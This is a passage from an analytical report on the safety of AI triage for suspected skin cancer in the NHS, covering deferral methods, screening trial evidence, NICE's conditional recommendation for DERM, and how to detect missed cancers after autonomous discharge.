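Uncertainty can also be the wrong basis for choosing which cases to defer. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to assess descriptions of lung nodules, and defers a nodule when its estimated probability of cancer is close to 50%. (The language model decides 76.5% of cases, and the rest go to another AI model rather than a clinician.) A similar rule for moles could clear one with a 5% risk of melanoma as "95% benign", because 5% is far from 50%, even though it is well above a 3% action threshold. For moles like the woman's, the cases worth deferring are those near the action threshold, where a little more evidence could change the decision.

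*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) reports that selective prediction, which lets a model defer uncertain cases, made results worse in intensive care. The main model used patients' records and chest X-rays to predict 25 conditions. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients, was 0.739 for all patients but averaged 0.705 with selective prediction. Performance was least stable for conditions on which the model was poorly calibrated, mostly the rarer ones. Temperature scaling, which doesn't reorder patients, left the 0.705 average unchanged. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average to 0.764.

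They attribute the fall to miscalibration, but some of it may come from how they measured performance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 patients a 40% risk of a rare condition and 900 patients a 2% risk. Then 40 of the first group and 18 of the second have the condition, and the AUROC is 0.81. With a 50% threshold, the model classifies every patient as unaffected and is wrong for 5.8% of them. Deferring the 100 patients it is least certain about sends 40 of the 58 affected patients to a clinician and cuts the error rate among the rest to 2%. But the AUROC among the remaining patients falls to 0.5, because they all have the same score.

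Their evidence of miscalibration has a similar weakness. Among patients who had a given condition, the main model's calibration error averaged 49 percentage points. But a model that correctly gives everyone a 10% risk would have an error of 90 points among patients who have the condition.

The study still identifies a danger for rare diseases. In the invented example, the 18 affected patients whom the model keeps look exactly like the 882 healthy ones. A hospital that relied on the model to find those 18 would miss them, even though the overall error rate had fallen.

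### Learning where the clinician does better

Selective prediction assumes that a clinician will do better on cases that are hard for the software. *Learned deferral* checks this assumption against past cases. The best-known medical example is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), developed mainly at Google and DeepMind and described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022). It works with an existing diagnostic AI and needs only that system's score.

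1. The developers collect past cases with the AI's score, the clinician's reading and the true diagnosis.
2. For each score, they estimate how often clinicians flag patients with the disease and patients without it.
3. They compare the clinicians' results at that score with the AI's.
4. For a new patient, CoDoC accepts the AI's answer at scores where the AI does better, and otherwise leaves the case to clinicians, who read it without the AI.

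In symbols, CoDoC defers at score z if this sum is positive:

λ × f₁(z) × [c₁(z) − a(z)] + (1 − λ) × f₀(z) × [a(z) − c₀(z)]

f₁ and f₀ are the shares of cancers and of harmless cases that have this score, and c₁ and c₀ are the shares of each that clinicians flag. The value of a is 1 if the AI flags cases with this score and 0 if it clears them. The first half is the gain in sensitivity from asking a clinician, and the second is the gain in specificity. The developers choose λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much sensitivity matters.

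Suppose the AI clears a range of scores that contains 4% of all cancers and 6% of all harmless cases. Clinicians would flag 60% of those cancers and 10% of those harmless cases. Deferring to them would raise sensitivity by 2.4 points and lower specificity by 0.6 points, so with λ at 0.5 the cases go to a clinician. A lower range contains 1% of cancers and 30% of harmless cases, and clinicians would flag 40% of those cancers and 3% of those harmless cases. Deferring would raise sensitivity by 0.4 points and lower specificity by 0.9 points, so the AI decides. If λ were 0.75, those cases would go to a clinician too.

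Past data contain few cancers, so the estimates for any one score are unreliable. CoDoC therefore smooths them across neighbouring scores. Without smoothing, many deferral rules fit the past cases equally well, and the data don't show which will work on new patients.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. CoDoC, deferring some cases to the usual two readers and arbitration, needed 66% fewer human readings than that process alone. They report 25% fewer false positives with equivalent cancer detection, though their listed specificities (96.1% without CoDoC and 96.9% with it) imply a reduction closer to 20%.

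No patient's care depended on these decisions. The researchers combined the AI's scores with readings that radiologists had made years earlier, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical settings "hypothetical". Radiologists might read differently if they knew that the AI had sent them every case in their queue.

CoDoC also depends on the AI and clinicians making different mistakes, and on being able to tell from the score where those differences occur. In tuberculosis screening with chest X-rays, it improved specificity for three of five commercial products. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no rule based on the score could have helped significantly. The AI and clinicians complemented each other better in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis of the liver and the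 model at diagnosing early scarring, and a similar deferral system reduced the number of assessments radiologists made by 73.7% to 92.0%.

An NHS skin clinic would struggle to assemble the data for step 1. It would need DERM's scores, which the dermatologist doesn't see, and the true diagnosis of lesions that everyone thought harmless. CoDoC can also fail to send a clinician the cases where the AI is confident but wrong. If very few cancers have a low score, the ones a clinician would catch may not outweigh her false alarms among the many harmless lesions with that score.

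### A guarantee that holds on average

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single diagnosis with a list, and guarantees how often the list contains the right one. It needs lesions with known diagnoses that developers kept out of training. With 99 such lesions and a target of 90%, it works like this:

1. For each known lesion, subtract the score of the true diagnosis from 1. A large result means that the model was badly wrong.
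2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new lesion, list every diagnosis with a score of at least 30% (1 − 0.7).
4. If the list contains only "benign", the software decides. Otherwise a clinician does.

A lesion scored 55% benign and 40% melanoma would have both on its list, so it would go to the dermatologist.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranking. If the new lesion comes from the same population as the 99, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when ranked with theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. In general, with n known lesions and an allowed error rate of α, the developers use the result in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores, but a poor model produces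 longer lists and more deferrals.

But the 90% is an average over all patients. Among 1,000 lesions, 60 of them cancers, the lists could contain the right diagnosis for 880 of the 940 harmless lesions but only 20 of the cancers. That total of 900 meets the 90% guarantee, yet the software could send home the other 40 people with cancer.

Developers can prevent this by running the procedure separately on cancers, so that the guarantee applies to them. But a 99% guarantee for melanoma requires at least 99 melanomas with known diagnoses, and the DERM-005 trial had eight.

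Even then, 99% is an average over easy and difficult melanomas. A pale melanoma that resembles a harmless spot might have a far lower chance of a correct list, while typical dark ones have a chance above 99%. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 99% for every kind of patient unless it produces lists too long to be useful. The guarantee also no longer holds if the hospital's patients or cameras differ from those behind the 99 known lesions.

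### Finding cases that look certain

To catch confident errors, a hospital needs a way to choose cases that doesn't depend on the software's confidence. One option is to predict when a clinician would disagree with the software. In *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction* (2023), Sanchez, Alford and colleagues studied a chest X-ray tool at a hospital in Vietnam, using images from 9,775 patients. Averaged across findings, the radiologist's final report differed from the AI in 6.5% of cases.

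One proposed screen starts with urgent findings on which the radiologist is predicted to disagree with the AI, and requires her to answer yes or no to each. If she rejects an urgent AI finding that another model rates as trustworthy, the system refers it to a second radiologist. The system adds findings to the report or leaves them out automatically when it predicts agreement, but the radiologist can change them.

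The estimated saving in radiologists' effort was only 4.8%, and it came from a simulation. Sanchez and colleagues assumed a predictor that catches 80% of disagreements with 3% false alarms, and they guessed how much effort each step takes. One radiologist labelled more than 99% of the images, so a predictor trained on those labels would learn that person's habits.

In skin triage, a clinician's disagreement with the AI is a poor substitute for evidence that the AI was wrong. None of the Birmingham readers' overrides of the newer DERM version found a cancer, so a model trained on them would learn which harmless moles worry consultants. It couldn't learn to find cancers that the consultants had also accepted as benign, because those cases would be recorded as agreement.

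Random sampling avoids this problem. If a hospital sends a dermatologist one in 20 lesions labelled benign, regardless of the AI's score, confident errors are as likely to be reviewed as any others. The sample protects few patients directly, since out of 10,000 cleared lesions it would include 500 and, at the 0.38% rate, about two of the roughly 38 cancers. It is mainly useful for estimating how many errors remain in the other 9,500, so it can supplement a deferral rule but not replace one.

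### Breast screening with fewer readings

The strongest clinical evidence for selective reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or the usual screening with two readers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so AI never cleared a mammogram by itself.

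The software also helped the radiologists find cancers. They could see every risk score. For scores of 8 to 10, they first read the images unaided and then saw marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall the 1% of women at highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

| | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen readings** | 61,248 | 109,692 |
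| **Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Interval cancers, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first two rows come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and amount to 44.2% fewer readings and 29% more cancers found. About a third of the extra cancers were *in situ*, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. Some of those might never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't by itself prove that women were better off.

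Interval cancers are a better test, because they include those that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, which rules out the 20% increase that the trial had set as its limit. AI-supported reading was therefore not much worse on this measure, and may have been better.

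The trial introduced the allocation rule and the detection marks together, so it can't show how the rule would perform alone. All the reading also took place at one site, with mammograms from one manufacturer's machines, and a rule based on a fixed score may need adjusting elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's software at 12 NHS sites, where the threshold needed recalibrating because the data had shifted.

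PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites, covered a wider range of machines and radiologists. Two radiologists still read every examination, but each could choose a viewer with AI support. The software tagged 56.7% of examinations "normal". Its "safety net" warned radiologists who were about to clear an examination it had rated highly suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.7 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with a similar recall rate.

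Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 warnings they saw, and those cases led to 204 cancer diagnoses. But PRAIM wasn't randomised. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for examinations tagged "normal" and other software for the rest, so the researchers adjusted for this statistically.

Eisemann and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower. But the simulation could count only cancers that the radiologists had found. The study had not yet reported interval cancers, so it can't show how many cancers both the software and the radiologists missed.

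The "normal" tag may have affected the readers. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with that tag, or one in about 7,700. In the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer for the final report, they found 25 among 107,164, or one in about 4,300. The difference could be due to chance or to how the radiologists chose their cases, but automation bias would produce the same pattern. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds reading "normal" examinations and 30 seconds reading those without a tag or warning.

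### Eye screening and chest X-rays

In diabetic eye screening, software can give a patient the result without any clinician reading the images, which goes further than either breast study. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) reported the pivotal trial of one such system, IDx-DR, in 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites. Staff photographed patients' retinas, and the software recommended either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. It identified 87.2% of patients with more than mild diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. The trial compared the software's results with expert grading of more detailed images, and didn't measure whether patients kept their sight.

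Algorithms have varied widely in accuracy on routine images. In 2021, Lee and colleagues tested seven eye-screening algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans, and sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. The test was retrospective, using images that people had already graded for the patients' care.

The clearest benefit so far is that more patients get screened. In the ACCESS trial (2024), which randomised 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered an AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist as usual. But the trial measured attendance, and many patients in the comparison group had no examination at all. Without AI, a patient on the urgent skin cancer pathway would still see a dermatologist or have one review the photographs.

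For chest X-rays, the evidence on autonomous reporting of normal films comes mainly from retrospective studies. Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran a commercial tool on the films of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals and compared its results with those of expert radiologists. The tool would have autonomously reported 120 of the 429 normal films, or 7.8% of all the films. It would also have reported 10 of the 1,100 abnormal films as normal, including one with a critical finding.

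In 2024, the same group tested another product on 1,961 films. With the threshold set to catch at least 98% of the films with a significant abnormality, the software could clear up to 52.7% of the films without one. Both studies measured how well the software agreed with experts' readings of films that radiologists had all reported as usual, so neither could show what happens to patients whose films nobody reads.

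### What carries over to skin lesions

As in these tasks, most patients in skin triage don't have the disease, a missed case is worse than a false alarm, and the software can leave images it can't use to a clinician. MASAI's rule could work in a skin clinic if Skin Analytics gave hospitals DERM's scores as well as its labels. A hospital could have one dermatologist read most benign results and two read those closest to a threshold. But that would take more reading than having one dermatologist read every benign result, whereas MASAI saved work because the usual practice was to have two readers for each scan.

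The breast results don't support letting software discharge patients on its own, because in both studies at least one radiologist read every examination. The cases that software labels safe also carry different risks in breast screening and skin cancer triage. Radiologists in PRAIM found 45 cancers among 262,055 examinations tagged "normal", or 0.17 per 1,000. The rate among lesions that DERM clears is about 3.8 per 1,000, more than 20 times as high. The comparison is rough, since PRAIM had no count of the cancers that radiologists missed and most of DERM's misses are basal cell carcinomas.

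Screening programmes also give patients another chance to have missed disease found. A woman in MASAI would normally have another mammogram within two years, and a person cleared by IDx-DR should have new photographs in a year. A patient discharged by DERM has no further appointment, so somebody has to notice that the lesion has changed. Swedish researchers could link most women to a cancer registry and count interval cancers, whereas NHS records of basal cell carcinoma are incomplete.

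Mammograms and retinal photographs follow a standard set of views, and the software assesses all of them. In a skin clinic, the patient, the GP and the person taking the photographs decide which lesions to include, so a deferral rule based on DERM's score can't refer a melanoma to a clinician if it wasn't photographed.

Every rule based on the score could fail to send the woman with the darkening mole to a clinician if the mole looks ordinary in the dermoscopic picture, because DERM doesn't use her history. A hospital could add a rule that sends a patient to a dermatologist if she reports a change since the referral or has a close relative with melanoma, whatever label DERM gives. Unlike a stricter limit on uncertainty, this rule would use evidence that the software never had. The hospital would have to test how many patients the rule selects and how many cancers it finds.

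## Deciding to remove the clinician's review, and checking afterwards

A rule that picks out patients like the woman with the darkening mole still lets most other benign labels take effect unread. A hospital that wants to work this way should settle five questions first, in this order:

1. What care would these patients get otherwise?
2. Given that care, how many missed cancers are acceptable?
3. Which patients does that limit apply to?
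4. What evidence would show that the service stays within it?
5. What result would bring the clinician's review back?

The *miss rate* here is the share of discharged lesions that are cancer, about 0.38% in the table of 1,000 lesions. That rate could be excellent if patients would otherwise wait three months for a dermatologist, but unacceptable if they could see one next week.

### What patients would get instead

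NICE compared DERM with dermatologists who review photographs remotely and with dermatologists who see patients in person. Estimates of the remote reviews' specificity range from 35% to 84.3%, so DERM might save dermatologists a great deal of work or hardly any.

A hospital that already has a second read needs to compare DERM alone with DERM plus a second read. NICE quotes an estimate that a second read would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Suppose the hospital gets 10,000 urgent referrals a year and DERM can assess 7,500 of them, including 450 cancers. DERM alone would miss 22 or 23 cancers, and DERM with a second read would miss 9. Skin Analytics estimates 900 appointments and £60,000 for the second read, which is roughly 67 appointments and £4,400 for each extra cancer found. Most of the extra cancers would be basal cell carcinomas.

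The shortage of dermatologists is the best argument for accepting those 13 or 14 missed cancers. Dermatology services in England had a backlog of 441,000 appointments in July 2024, and a national review found that at least ten trusts had no consultant dermatologist in 2021. If the hospital gave its 900 appointments to patients whom DERM had flagged, about 15% of whom have cancer, roughly 135 people with cancer would be seen sooner. But they might be seen only a week or two sooner, while a missed cancer can grow for months.

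The hospital might also free fewer than 900 appointments. Clinical experts told NICE that some patients on the urgent pathway have an inflammatory skin condition, which a dermatologist would diagnose and treat at the first visit. If DERM discharges these patients, they join the routine waiting list and still need an appointment with a dermatologist.

### An acceptable miss rate

The obvious standard is that the software should miss no more than dermatologists do. *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a 2024 report by Edge Health for an NHS England programme, pooled studies of how well dermatologists rule out melanoma. According to Stanciuc, dermatologists who ruled out melanoma face to face were right 98.9% of the time, and DERM was right 99.8% of the time at a similar prevalence. At those rates, dermatologists would miss 11 melanomas per 1,000 discharges and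 DERM would miss 2.

Skin Analytics (2026) cites this report as independent proof that DERM performs at least as well as a face-to-face dermatologist, which is a broader claim than the report supports. The report compares results only for melanoma, and the dermatologists' results come from separate studies whose patients may have been harder to judge. A test's negative predictive value can also rise because the test clears fewer lesions, and in the DERM-003 trial DERM cleared far fewer harmless lesions than the dermatologists did.

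NICE points out that neither DERM-003 nor DERM-005 tested whether DERM and dermatologists are equivalent. Its committee still agreed, correctly, that no evidence suggests DERM is less sensitive, but trials this small could easily have missed a real difference.

A hospital could instead set its own limits, such as a miss rate of 0.1% for melanoma and 0.5% for all skin cancers. The 0.5% limit matches the company's claim to rule out cancer correctly 99.5% of the time.

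Those limits should apply to each important group of patients as well as to the average. A service could meet the 0.5% limit overall while missing far more cancers in people over 80, because skin cancer is more common at that age. Nobody has enough data to say whether DERM meets any limit for people with black or brown skin.

### How many patients a proof needs

Suppose a hospital thoroughly checks n discharged patients and finds no missed cancers. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the *rule of three*. To rule out a miss rate of 0.5% or higher with 95% confidence, the hospital needs to check about 600 discharged patients and find no missed cancers. If it finds any, it needs to check more patients.

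| Missed cancers found | Discharges needed to rule out a 0.5% miss rate |
|---|---|
| **0** | 600 |
| **1** | 950 |
| **2** | 1,260 |
| **5** | 2,100 |

A service with a true miss rate of 0.38% would be acceptable but would usually fail the first test. On average, 600 discharges would include about 2.3 missed cancers, and the chance of finding none is only 10%. Because 0.38% is close to the 0.5% limit, a hospital would need about 20,000 discharges for an 80% chance of showing that its miss rate is below the limit.

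Each of those discharges also has to be verified, by a biopsy or by long enough follow-up, because a large sample with missing results can be less informative than a small one with complete results. The newer version of DERM cleared 1,783 patients in Birmingham and West Suffolk, none of whom is known to have had cancer. If all of them had been confirmed cancer-free, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 0.17%. The York team's later accuracy figures imply a rate nearer 0.85% at those hospitals' prevalence.

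Comparing DERM with dermatologists takes more cancers still. Suppose dermatologists catch 95% of cancers, and researchers want to show that DERM's sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points lower. This is a *non-inferiority* test. If one group of patients gets DERM and another gets a dermatologist, the number of cancers needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,470

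With the 1.645, software that is 2 points worse than the dermatologists has at most a 5% chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives software that is just as good as them an 80% chance. At a prevalence of 6%, each group would need about 24,500 lesions, of which about 1,470 would be cancers. DERM-005 had 67 cancers in total. Narrowing the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number of lesions needed.

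A *paired* design, in which DERM and a dermatologist assess the same lesions independently, needs fewer. Each cancer then counts for both sides, and only the cancers on which they disagree affect the comparison. If d is the share of cancers that one catches and the other misses, the total needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d ÷ 0.02²

If their mistakes were unrelated, d would be 9.5% and the study would need about 1,470 cancers, half as many as it would need with separate groups. But people and software tend to miss some of the same lesions, which lowers d. If d were 5%, the study would need about 770 cancers, or about 12,900 lesions if 6% of them are cancers.

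DERM-005 already used a paired design. At the NHS thresholds, DERM missed four of the 67 cancers and the dermatologists missed two, so they disagreed on between two and six. A trial with that rate of disagreement would need about 460 to 1,400 cancers.

Pairing also makes verification easier. A cancer that both sides miss doesn't change which of them found more, so researchers can concentrate on verifying the lesions where they disagree. DERM-005 didn't verify the 35 lesions that the dermatologists discharged and DERM would have flagged. A paired study still can't measure the miss rate unless researchers also follow up a sample of the lesions that both sides cleared.

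### How NICE came to recommend DERM

Walton and colleagues' review went to NICE's committee in January 2024, which recommended more research rather than use in its draft guidance. But on 1 May 2025, NICE published a recommendation that hospitals can use DERM for three years while the company gathers evidence.

The change came from an appeal to a resolution panel, in which objectors claimed that NICE had breached its own published process. NICE was conducting an *early value assessment*, a review of whether a promising technology can be used safely while evidence is still being collected. According to NICE, the panel found that the committee hadn't followed the framework for such decisions. The committee had accepted that DERM might halve referrals to dermatologists, that it would not miss more cancers than a dermatologist reviewing individual lesions, and that hospitals could reduce the risks.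 The panel concluded that these findings should have led to a conditional recommendation.

This is a defensible way to decide under a shortage, because waiting for perfect evidence also harms patients. But the panel was reinterpreting the committee's findings, so the reversal doesn't show that better accuracy data had become available.

NICE attached these conditions:

- the company must be generating the evidence in NICE's plan, and must confirm this every year;
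- DERM must have regulatory approval, including NHS England's own approval for digital technology;
- a clinician must review lesions in people with black or brown skin;
- somebody must monitor DERM's performance regularly;
- hospitals should add other safeguards "when necessary", such as a second read for everyone or a national system of oversight.

NICE revised the evidence plan in March 2026. According to its list of changes, evidence comparing DERM's accuracy with that of remote dermatologists is no longer "essential" and now only "further supports" the committee's decision. The essential evidence is DERM's effect on workload, costs and waiting, and its accuracy in skin types V and VI. NICE also wants results for autonomous use and for use with a second read.

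NICE rates the existing evidence on comparative accuracy as "good indirect evidence". That seems generous, because the committee had said it couldn't be certain DERM was as sensitive as remote dermatologists, and the trial that compared them directly included only 67 cancers. Under the revised plan, NICE could in principle recommend routine autonomous use without a direct comparison large enough to show whether DERM is as sensitive.

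Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM* describes the study that could settle the question. NICE knew of no ongoing studies when it first published its plan, but NHS England has since commissioned REAL-DERM. The study will use the records of at least 200,000 adults at up to 16 trusts, half from pathways with DERM and half from pathways without AI. It will separate autonomous use from other uses of DERM. NHS and university researchers will analyse the results, and Skin Analytics will have no say in how they report them.

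At a prevalence of 6%, each half would contain about 6,000 cancers, enough in theory to test a margin of 1 point. But REAL-DERM compares up to eight hospital teams with up to eight others. Their patients, GPs and photographers will differ, and adding patients doesn't remove those differences. The study also relies on routine records, so it can count a missed cancer only if somebody diagnoses it later.

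Even 100,000 DERM patients may be too few to settle the question for darker skin. If 3% of them have skin types V or VI and about 1% of those have cancer, the study will contain about 30 of these cancers, roughly half the minimum of 59 needed to show a sensitivity of at least 95%. The 1% is a guess based on one cancer in 94 lesions. REAL-DERM is still being set up, and NICE's three years end in May 2028.

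### Objections from patients' representatives and dermatologists

The lay members of NICE's committee preferred face-to-face assessment, which they considered more thorough, and were especially concerned about AI used without a clinician's review. They also thought that people discharged by AI alone might not trust the result and would go back to their GP. If many do, some of the saved appointments will move to general practice.

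Patients who have used the service are more positive. In interviews with 21 people offered DERM at four sites, most of the praise was for its speed, although some said a clinician's review mattered to their acceptance of AI. People who agree to be interviewed may not be typical, and patients can't tell from a quick discharge whether it was correct.

The lay members are right that a clinic visit can reveal more. A dermatologist who sees the patient can examine the rest of her skin and notice a melanoma that nobody referred. But the clinical experts told NICE that clinics are currently too busy for full-body examinations, so many patients wouldn't get this advantage anyway.

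The British Association of Dermatologists objected to autonomous use when NICE announced its decision. The association advised that "all patients should have some input from a dermatologist" until there is more evidence, as quoted in The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*.

The Association doesn't appear to have withdrawn that advice, though its later public position is more welcoming in tone. In the British Association of Dermatologists' *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer* (2025), published two months after NICE's decision, the chair of its AI working party says the Association is "keen to see if [AI] can safely triage" urgent referrals. In the statement, the Association calls for clearer regulation, more diverse data and better training, but doesn't say what evidence would be enough to drop the dermatologist's input.

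In a more recent study, *Establishing research priorities for artificial intelligence approaches in dermatology*, Ramessur, Carson and Scott (2026) surveyed clinicians over several rounds and similarly concluded that they see AI as "augmentation, not replacement". This describes what the participants want from AI, not the Association's policy.

Hospitals could follow the Association's advice and still gather evidence on accuracy. A second read exposes some of DERM's mistakes, so a hospital that keeps it learns more about missed cancers than one that drops it. But following the advice would prevent anyone from measuring how autonomous use affects waiting times or the number of patients who come back.

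The company's main reply is that patients already face long delays. Skin Analytics' *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023), written two years before NICE's decision, pointed out that 17,454 people with urgent skin referrals had waited more than four weeks for a first assessment in a single quarter. That is a strong argument for using DERM to sort the queue, but a weaker one for dropping the second read, because a hospital could use DERM and still have someone briefly check the benign results within two days, as Birmingham did.

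### Moving from a second read to autonomous use

NHS England allows hospitals to drop the second read once they have "local confidence in implementation practices". According to Skin Analytics, this wording dates from a December 2025 update, when NHS England also published a toolkit for hospitals. The company describes the update as a recommendation that trusts move to autonomous use, but NHS England's wording only permits it.

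NHS England doesn't define "local confidence". Skin Analytics considers DERM's accuracy already established, so it takes the term to mean confidence that staff photograph lesions well and apply the exclusions correctly. That interpretation is partly sensible, because a single hospital can't establish DERM's accuracy itself. If a hospital kept the second read for 500 benign results, a 0.38% miss rate would mean about two cancers among them, and the readers might not spot either.

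The same 500 reads can show whether staff use DERM properly. If readers find that 25 of the lesions should have been excluded, the true share is probably between 3% and 7%, which is precise enough to act on. A hospital should therefore set targets for exclusion errors and unusable images before it starts, and keep the second read until it meets them.

Evidence of accuracy has to be pooled from many hospitals. Thomas and colleagues suggest dropping the second read only after DERM has met its sensitivity targets for at least six months at two or more sites. This standard is better than an undefined "confidence", but the Birmingham and West Suffolk study met it even though many results may still have been missing. The rule should also set a minimum for how complete the follow-up must be.

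Hospitals are adopting DERM faster than researchers are producing evidence about it. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Supporting faster diagnosis in dermatology through AI* reports that five of the region's six acute trusts were using it by April 2026. The same month, Bradford began a three-year programme, according to Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (2026).

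The largest rollout starts in the South East this autumn. The details come from Skin Analytics, although NHS England's regional chief medical officer, Daghni Rajasingam, endorses the plan in the company's announcement. The company says the rollout covers 9 million people and will last three years. Based on its modelling, it estimates that hospitals could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment, which would free 13,500 consultant hours a year. Stanciuc notes that the company gives the figure as "up to 40%" elsewhere in the announcement, and that nobody has published the value of the contract.

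The announcement says the AI can discharge patients with benign lesions autonomously. It doesn't mention a second read, either as a first stage or for people with black or brown skin. Trusts may still plan to follow NHS England's advice on both.

If the region accounts for about 100,000 of England's 650,000 urgent referrals, discharging a third of them would send home about 33,000 people a year. On the company's own figure of 99.5%, about 165 of those people would have skin cancer. Dermatologists would also have sent some of those 165 home, so the number to watch is the difference between how many people with cancer the AI discharges and how many dermatologists would have.

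NICE warned hospitals to consider, when agreeing the length of contracts, that its recommendation may change after three years. The South East's programme is contracted to run until about autumn 2029, more than a year after NICE's evidence period ends.

### Finding missed cancers after discharge

Regulators require manufacturers to monitor their devices after release, but Thomas and colleagues point out that they don't specify which data to collect or how often.

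The simplest check is to search for *repeat presentations*, where patients come back with the same lesion. Hospitals can encourage patients to do this. NHS England's *Exploring the future* says that patients discharged by AI should get a text message after six months that prompts them to check the lesion and explains how to return.

The number of missed cancers the hospital finds depends heavily on how long it searches for them. Before July 2021, four lesions went through the Birmingham pathway twice and proved to be cancer the second time. Only one came back within six months, the period Thomas and colleagues use to count a missed cancer, so a search of that length would have missed the other three. DERM hadn't cleared any of the four, so these weren't its errors.

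A hospital also can't track patients who go elsewhere. *Registry linkage* can find their later diagnoses by matching the list of discharged patients against national cancer records, and NICE's plan names the national registry as a possible source. This should work well for melanoma, but it works less well for basal cell carcinoma, which official statistics leave out because it is so common. Someone also has to check each match by hand, because a melanoma on the woman's back wouldn't mean that DERM had misjudged the mole on her calf.

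Biopsy results from the hospital are easier to get. According to NICE, Skin Analytics takes £2.30 off the £38.20 price of a fully reviewed referral if the hospital shares them. But they come mostly from patients DERM flagged, because few discharged patients have a biopsy.

Rechecking a random sample of discharges would find too few missed cancers to track the miss rate at one hospital. If Birmingham rechecked one in 20 of its discharges, or about 140 a year, a reader who caught half of the missed cancers in that sample would find one roughly every four years. The sample is more useful for spotting badly taken photographs and lesions that staff should have excluded, which are much more common than missed cancers.

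Each missed cancer then needs a root cause analysis. The panel that Thomas and colleagues describe decides whether the lesion should have been excluded, looked unusual, or exposed a weakness in the AI. For a patient who came back, the panel also judges whether the cancer was already there at the first visit. The cause determines the remedy, such as retraining staff who keep photographing lumps under the skin or updating software that misreads pale melanomas.

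NICE also suggests that hospitals with a second read track how often the reader disagrees with DERM. A falling rate might indicate automation bias. It might also mean that the software has improved or that readers have learned which harmless lesions to leave alone, so a hospital would need to add images with known diagnoses to find out the cause.

### Testing a new software version

DERM doesn't change by itself, but Skin Analytics replaces it with a new version from time to time. Before switching, the company can run both versions on the same stored images. Because this comparison is paired, a few hundred to about 1,500 confirmed cancers would be enough for a 2-point margin. Skin Analytics says DERM has found more than 25,000.

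However, stored images favour the old version. Most of the cancers in the collection are there because the old version flagged them, and many of those it missed were never diagnosed. The old version would therefore look almost perfect, and catching different cancers would not improve the new version's score. This bias makes the test stricter for the new version, which is safer, but a pass provides little information about the cancers both versions miss.

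The hospital should therefore also run the new version in the background alongside the old one for a few weeks and send a dermatologist every lesion that only the new version would clear. The patients with these lesions are the ones the update puts at risk. If there are few of them, the extra reading takes little time.

### How long a doubled miss rate could go unnoticed

Suppose a faulty batch of lenses doubles the miss rate from 0.38% to 0.76%. The number of missed cancers varies by chance from month to month, so the hospital has to wait until the excess is too large to attribute to chance.

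A reasonable rule is to wait until 10 missed cancers would normally have occurred, and to raise an alarm if there have been 16 or more. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 5%. If the rate of missed cancers has doubled, 20 would be expected, and the count would reach 16 or more 84% of the time.

At a miss rate of 0.38%, a service would discharge about 2,600 patients for every 10 cancers it missed. For 10 missed melanomas, the figure is 25,000, using the 0.04% miss rate from Chelsea and Westminster Hospital's claim. Between April and October 2022, the newer version of DERM marked 1,486 patients for discharge in Birmingham (about 230 a month) and 297 in West Suffolk (about 46 a month). The table shows how long each site would take to reach these totals at that pace, and how long the whole of the South East would take at 33,000 discharges a year.

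| | Birmingham | West Suffolk | South East, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any skin cancer** | 11 months | Nearly 5 years | 1 month |
| **Melanoma** | 9 years | 45 years | 9 months |

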